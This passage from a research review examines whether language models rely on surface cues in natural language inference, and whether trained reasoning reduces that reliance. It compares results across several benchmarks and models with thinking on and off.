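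| | Accuracy on intact cue-free items (%) | R without nouns, MNLI-style / cue-free | R with only nouns and verbs, MNLI-style / cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97 | 72 / 47 | 49 / 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 98 | 75 / 57 | 50 / 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95 | 73 / 54 | 59 / 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98 | 54 / 45 | 50 / 68 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 60 / 51 | 56 / 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97 | 53 / 49 | 46 / 70 |
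| Mistral Large 3 | 93 | 52 / 37 | 42 / 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 94 | 50 / 42 | not tested |

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on MNLI-style items than on cue-free ones. When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items. This reversal fits the shortcut explanation well, because 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions contained a negation word and none of the cue-free ones did. Memorization can't explain the reversal, because the items were new.

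With about 150 items in each style, the margin of error for a single model's difference is around 15 points. In the no-noun condition, only Qwen and the two OLMo models have clearly larger differences. The agreement among all eight models is more convincing, although they were tested on the same items, so any peculiarities of those items would affect all of them. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, and in most cases only one volunteer checked each item.

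The models got 93% to 98% of the intact cue-free items right (first column), so they can draw these inferences when the best-known cues are absent. Using a cue in a damaged sentence doesn't show that a model depends on it when the sentence is whole. A high MNLI score doesn't show this either, because a model could get one through inference or by relying on cues.

### The model that reasoned first

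Grok 4.7, which can't run without reasoning, kept 43% of its above-chance performance on MNLI and 38% on ANLI when nouns were removed. This pattern seems to differ from that of the other models, but it is weak evidence that reasoning removes the effect of MNLI's cues because it comes from one model and the first 400 items of each task, with no direct condition for comparison.

Grok also returns no answer scores to recenter, so only its raw accuracy is available. Using raw accuracy for DeepSeek would have cut its MNLI figure by more than half, so Grok's 43% may be too low. The fairest comparison is with Mistral Large 3, which also had only raw accuracy. It kept 36% on MNLI and 23% on ANLI, a 13-point gap, while Grok's gap was 5 points. Grok's MNLI figure alone has a margin of error of more than 10 points.

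On MNLI, Grok showed no reliable difference between easy and hard items. But when nouns were removed from the new MNLI-style items, its score fell 23 points less on the easy items than on the hard ones. One likely reason is that the new items contain stronger cues. The hypothesis-only classifier got 65.5% of them right, compared with 54.3% on MNLI. Reasoning also can't recover a missing noun, so if "not" is among the few words left in the hypothesis, "contradiction" may be the most sensible guess.

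### Cues in text written by models

Language models leave cues in the hypotheses they write more often than people do. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. They trained BERT to predict the labels from the hypotheses alone. It scored 86% to 96% on the model-written sets, compared with 72% on SNLI.

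The models often reused phrases. GPT-4 contradicted many captions by writing that people were "swimming in a pool", a phrase that appears more than 10,000 times in its 133,629 training pairs. In Mistral's data, 94% of the hypotheses containing "not" were contradictions. A simple classifier using only ten words labeled more than 60% of each model-written set correctly. Training or testing a model on such data without filtering it may therefore reward the shortcuts researchers want to avoid.

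### Hypotheses that a model already treats as true

Models can also use the facts in a hypothesis to answer without the evidence. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence from yes-or-no questions about biomedicine, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, probably because they had already learned many of the answers. This may also explain why, on ANLI, five of the six models with both figures kept more of their performance without the premise than without the nouns. If the nouns remain, a model may be able to judge whether a hypothesis about a real person or place is true without the premise.

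What a model has learned about the world can cause errors in language inference, because a true hypothesis doesn't always follow from the premise. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) first asked LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The models wrongly answered "entailment" about twice as often when they had called the hypothesis true. A manual check found that about 10% of the altered premises did entail their hypotheses, so some of the answers counted as wrong were correct.

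McKenna and colleagues included explanations in the four solved examples in their prompts, but these evidently did not prevent the bias. The researchers did not run the same test without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations reduced the bias. Balancing the wording of a dataset wouldn't remove this bias, because it comes from what a model learned before the test.

The same models also favored "entailment" when the verb phrase in the hypothesis was more common in ordinary text than the one in the premise. This often gives the right answer, because general words tend to be more common than specific ones. For example, "whisper" entails the more general "talk", but not the reverse.

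Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found the pattern in four newer models, including one trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. They scored how well each model ranked entailments above non-entailments, where 50 is chance. Scores were 8 to 14 points lower on pairs where word frequency pointed to the wrong answer. Fine-tuning the models on a set of logically valid inferences widened the gap to between 16 and 25 points. Scores rose by 1 to 18 points on pairs where frequency pointed to the right answer, but changed by less than 3 points in either direction where it pointed to the wrong one.

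## Whether models trained to reason do better than models prompted to reason

Most of the results so far come from models from 2022 to 2024 that were prompted to write out their reasoning. Developers train reasoning models to do this without such a prompt. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens and revise its steps, whereas the models in Mueller and colleagues' HANS experiment only filled in a short list of grammatical parts. In the available tests, trained reasoning greatly improves accuracy on long, complicated sentences but helps much less on inference items where several surface cues point to the same answer.

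### Short and long reasoning

Older results may not carry over because the length of the reasoning can reverse its effect. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sentences such as "Some boys play". Listeners usually take this to mean that not all boys play, although the sentence would be literally true if they all did. The researchers asked each model whether it would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all boys play", and varied only how long the model could think. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, an open model, drew such conclusions compared with no thinking.

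| Change in percentage points | 128 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | No early cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some", taken as "not all" | +37 | +5 | −22 | −28 |
| "Or", taken as "not both" | +4 | −15 | −31 | −36 |

A little thinking made the model much more likely to interpret "some" as "some but not all", while a lot of thinking made it less likely. The literal reading is correct in NLI, where "Some boys play" does not entail "Not all boys play". Whether reasoning appears to encourage loose inferences therefore depends on whether researchers stop the model at 128 tokens or let it finish.

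Full-length thinking made 30 of 40 open models more literal about "some", "or" or both, and 4 less literal. The looser reading was always the "yes" answer, so answering "no" more often could have produced the same result. Kou and colleagues therefore also asked whether the conclusion follows from the sentence, with three answer options instead of "yes" and "no". In that format, 21 of 24 models still became more literal. Claude Sonnet 4.6's readings of "some", however, became 21 points less literal in one format and 5 points more literal in the other.

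### One model with its reasoning on and off

Many current models can be run with their reasoning, often called thinking, on or off. Comparing the same model in both modes keeps size and training data fixed, unlike comparing an older model with a newer one.

Turning thinking on and off, however, compares trained reasoning with a direct answer, not with prompted reasoning. To compare it with prompted reasoning, the run with thinking off needs a prompt that asks for steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) may have unintentionally made this comparison in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*. They report that reasoning leaks into the answers of Qwen3 models even with thinking off. On problems from AIME, a high-school math competition, Qwen3-8B wrote about 4,100 tokens per answer in this mode, sometimes including words such as "wait". Another model, acting as judge, found reasoning in at least 92% of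 the answers it checked. But the prompt in their printed example includes the instruction to "reason step by step", so the steps in that answer are what the model was asked to write.

If the other questions used the same prompt, the scores with thinking off are scores for chain-of-thought prompting, and trained reasoning clearly beat it. Turning thinking on raised accuracy from 24% to 63% on AIME, from 83% to 93% on an easier set of math problems, and from 48% to 59% on graduate-level science questions. These tasks benefit from long calculation, which most NLI items don't need. Leakage should also be a smaller problem when the prompt allows only a bare answer, as in the two studies that follow.

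### Structure against plausibility

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami tested whether models work out who did what from a sentence's structure or guess from what usually happens. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, used center-embedded sentences, which place one clause inside another. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", the dog did the chasing and the cat did the meowing. Each further level adds a noun and a verb, as in these made-up sentences:

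- **Level 1:** The thief that the guard caught confessed.
- **Level 2:** The thief that the guard that the manager hired caught confessed.
- **Level 3:** The thief that the guard that the manager that the owner trusted hired caught confessed.

A reader parses such a sentence by pairing the last noun with the first verb and working outward. A level 6 sentence has seven nouns and seven verbs.

Knowing that dogs chase cats and guards catch thieves helps with these examples, so the benchmark also has implausible sentences with the same pattern, such as "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted." In these, the researchers gave each noun a verb that suits the next noun, and gave the last noun a verb that suits the first. A model that relies only on structure should do equally well on plausible and implausible sentences. There are 30 sentences of each kind at each level, with six questions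 about every noun, or 9,720 questions in all.

The cue here is world knowledge rather than shared words, and the task is question answering rather than NLI classification. But many HANS items require the same skill. To reject "The actor danced" after "The doctor near the actor danced", a model must identify "the doctor" as the subject of "danced".

Madhusudan and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off and on. They also compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, but these models were trained separately, so training may account for some of the difference. The next table covers the easy questions, which ask what someone did or who did something to them. Arrows point from no thinking to thinking.

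| Accuracy on easy questions (%) | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, plausible | 99 → 100 | 84 → 98 | 81 → 95 |
| Claude, implausible | 95 → 99 | 67 → 93 | 43 → 92 |
| Gemini, plausible | 97 → 80 | 82 → 87 | 55 → 79 |
| Gemini, implausible | 98 → 88 | 54 → 83 | 33 → 69 |
| DeepSeek, plausible | 100 → 98 | 68 → 95 | 46 → 90 |
| DeepSeek, implausible | 95 → 99 | 49 → 91 | 20 → 69 |

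Without thinking, plausibility made little difference at level 1 but a large one at level 6, where Claude scored 38 points higher on plausible sentences than on implausible ones. With thinking, that gap was only 3 points. Thinking clearly lowered only Gemini's scores, by 17 points on plausible sentences and 10 on implausible ones at level 1, and by 6 on plausible ones at level 2.

The medium questions ask how many entities a sentence contains, or what "the entity that was chased" did. The hard ones ask which events led to an action and what followed from it. The results for these questions look quite different when averaged over the six levels.

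| Average accuracy (%) | Questions | Plausible | Implausible | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Easy | 87 → 98 | 65 → 94 | 22 → 4 |
| | Medium | 68 → 87 | 68 → 74 | 0 → 13 |
| | Hard | 32 → 69 | 32 → 68 | 1 → 1 |
| Gemini | Easy | 76 → 85 | 54 → 78 | 22 → 6 |
| | Medium | 62 → 85 | 58 → 60 | 4 → 25 |
| | Hard | 22 → 50 | 19 → 38 | 3 → 11 |
| DeepSeek | Easy | 67 → 94 | 47 → 85 | 19 → 9 |
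| | Medium | 54 → 76 | 47 → 67 | 6 → 8 |
| | Hard | 39 → 58 | 37 → 52 | 2 → 5 |

Thinking raised average accuracy on both kinds of sentence for every type of question. It narrowed the gap between the two kinds only on the easy questions. It widened the gap in all three pairs on the medium questions, and for Gemini and DeepSeek on the hard ones. With each difficulty level weighted equally, the overall gap fell from 8 to 6 points for Claude and from 9 to 8 for DeepSeek, but rose from 10 to 14 for Gemini.

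Even the narrowing on easy questions is partly a ceiling effect, because two scores close to 100% can't be far apart. Comparing error counts avoids this problem. DeepSeek made 1.6 times as many errors on implausible sentences as on plausible ones without thinking, and 2.6 times as many with thinking. Claude's ratio rose from 2.7 to 3.2. Only Gemini's fell, from 1.9 to 1.4. Thinking removed most of Claude's and DeepSeek's errors on easy questions, but the remaining errors were at least as concentrated in implausible sentences as before.

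The widening on medium questions may have little to do with plausibility. Many of the verb phrases in the implausible sentences contain nouns, such as "delivered mail to", "read rights to" and "blared the siren at", and a model counting the entities in a sentence might include the mail or the siren. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 all did something similar with a plausible sentence about a lawyer, a judge and a mayor, in which the lawyer "prepared his case". The benchmark's answer was three entities, but they counted the case and answered four, which is reasonable. Long verb phrases also make it harder to see where one verb ends and the next begins, so the two kinds of sentence aren't matched as closely as intended.

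### A failed trace

One of Gemini's failures shows how a written analysis can lead a model to a familiar story. The level 4 sentence first introduces five people, each inside the previous one's clause: a waiter, a mailman, a teacher, a police officer and a photographer. The verbs then follow without a break:

> "seated photographed read rights to lectured to delivered mail"

The question was who read rights to the mailman. Pairing nouns and verbs from the inside out gives the answer:

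1. The photographer seated the police officer.
2. The police officer photographed the teacher.
3. The teacher read rights to the mailman.
4. The mailman lectured to the waiter.
5. The waiter delivered mail.

Gemini misread the first verb, taking "the photographer seated" to mean that the photographer was sitting down. It then gave each of the next three verbs a subject one noun too far inward. In its reading, the photographer photographed the police officer, the police officer read rights to the teacher, and the teacher lectured to the mailman. It noted that nobody read rights to the mailman, which was correct under that reading, and gave no answer.

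Madhusudan and colleagues describe this as a refusal to report an odd relationship. The trace fits a misreading better, since Gemini's conclusion follows from its analysis. But the misreading is suspiciously plausible, because it has photographers photographing, police officers reading rights and teachers lecturing. The benchmark gives each noun the next noun's verb, so a slip of one place restores these usual pairings. The trace doesn't show whether Gemini miscounted and the result was plausible enough that no check followed, or whether it settled on the usual pairings first.

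The other two models answered correctly, but only Claude's reasoning supported its answer. Claude identified a problem with its first analysis, restarted from the innermost clause and listed all five steps correctly in 601 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 generated 3,498 tokens, concluded that the sentence probably didn't specify who read rights to the mailman, and then guessed "the teacher" because an answer was required.

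### Several cues in one item

The closest test to the shortcuts in HANS comes from Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, which a later revision extended to newer models. They built NLI items in which up to five cues all favor "entailment":

- The hypothesis is more than five words shorter than the premise.
- The two sentences share over 80% of their words.
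- They score high on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.
- One of them contains a word such as "might" or "probably".
- The premise gives someone a mostly male occupation, and the hypothesis calls the person "he".

Individual cues of this kind still affect recent models. On 3,000 MNLI pairs with high word overlap, a third with each label, GPT-5.1 answered "entailment" for 43% and "neutral" for 21%.

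The benchmark has 6,000 items with all five cues and 6,000 with three of the cues chosen at random, again with balanced labels. Sun and colleagues ran four models on both sets, with and without thinking.

| Accuracy (%) | Three cues | Five cues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 68.6 → 71.4 | 53.2 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5 → 81.7 | 54.7 → 56.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7 → 87.9 | 55.8 → 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9 → 82.3 | 61.1 → 63.4 |

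Thinking raised all eight scores, but by only 0.6 to 2.3 points on the five-cue set. With 6,000 items, the margin of error for each score is about 1.3 points, and probably more because the items reuse 200 pairs of verb phrases. The only large gain was GPT-5.1's 17 points on the three-cue set. The researchers report fewer errors on neutral and contradiction items with thinking, which could reflect either weaker reliance on the cues or a general shift away from answering "entailment".

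The five-cue scores are hard to interpret because the neutral items typically depend on whom a pronoun refers to. One such item would pair the premise "Morgan is a plumber, builds furniture to decorate the home and save costs" with the hypothesis "He might build furniture to decorate the home." Sun and colleagues call this neutral because Morgan could be a woman, in which case "he" would be someone else. Most readers would probably assume that "he" is Morgan, and a model that does the same is following ordinary pronoun conventions as much as a stereotype about plumbers. The paper gives no human accuracy for comparison.

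Neutral items can't be the whole problem, though, because a model that got all of them wrong and everything else right would score 67%, and all the five-cue scores are lower. Some contradiction items are also strained. In one premise, Avery would organize meals only if 30 food boxes arrived, and 11 did. The hypothesis is that he "perhaps organized holiday meals after having delivered 30 food boxes", which confuses receiving boxes with delivering them. Thinking may have helped so little because some labels are debatable, and more reasoning doesn't make a model's answer match a debatable label.

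### HANS, PAWS and ANLI

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published result for HANS, PAWS or ANLI that compares one model with its reasoning on and off, which would be the direct test.

Sun and colleagues ran HANS on the same Qwen3-235B, but only with thinking off. It scored 76.2% with no solved examples and 79.8% with three from MNLI. Gemma 3 27B, another open model from 2025, scored 73.7% and 76.5% in the same two settings. Direct answers from large recent models therefore still leave plenty of room for reasoning to improve accuracy on HANS.

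Other results don't include a test with reasoning turned off. In Honda and Oka's tests, DeepSeek-R1 8B, a small model trained on another model's reasoning, did much worse on HANS than GPT-4o, but differences in size and training could easily explain that. Grok 4.7 has no setting that turns reasoning off.

Results on law school admission questions suggest that the benefit of thinking may depend on how much of a task is inference and how much is reading. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results for 1,037 questions from past exams. Turning thinking on raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy by 3.9 points on logical reasoning and by 0.2 points on reading comprehension. HANS items require very little logic once a model has read the grammar correctly, so they may be closer to reading comprehension. But the exam's passages are long and their grammar is ordinary, so they may not be a good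 guide to HANS. Thinking also helped a great deal with the center-embedded sentences, which are a reading task too.
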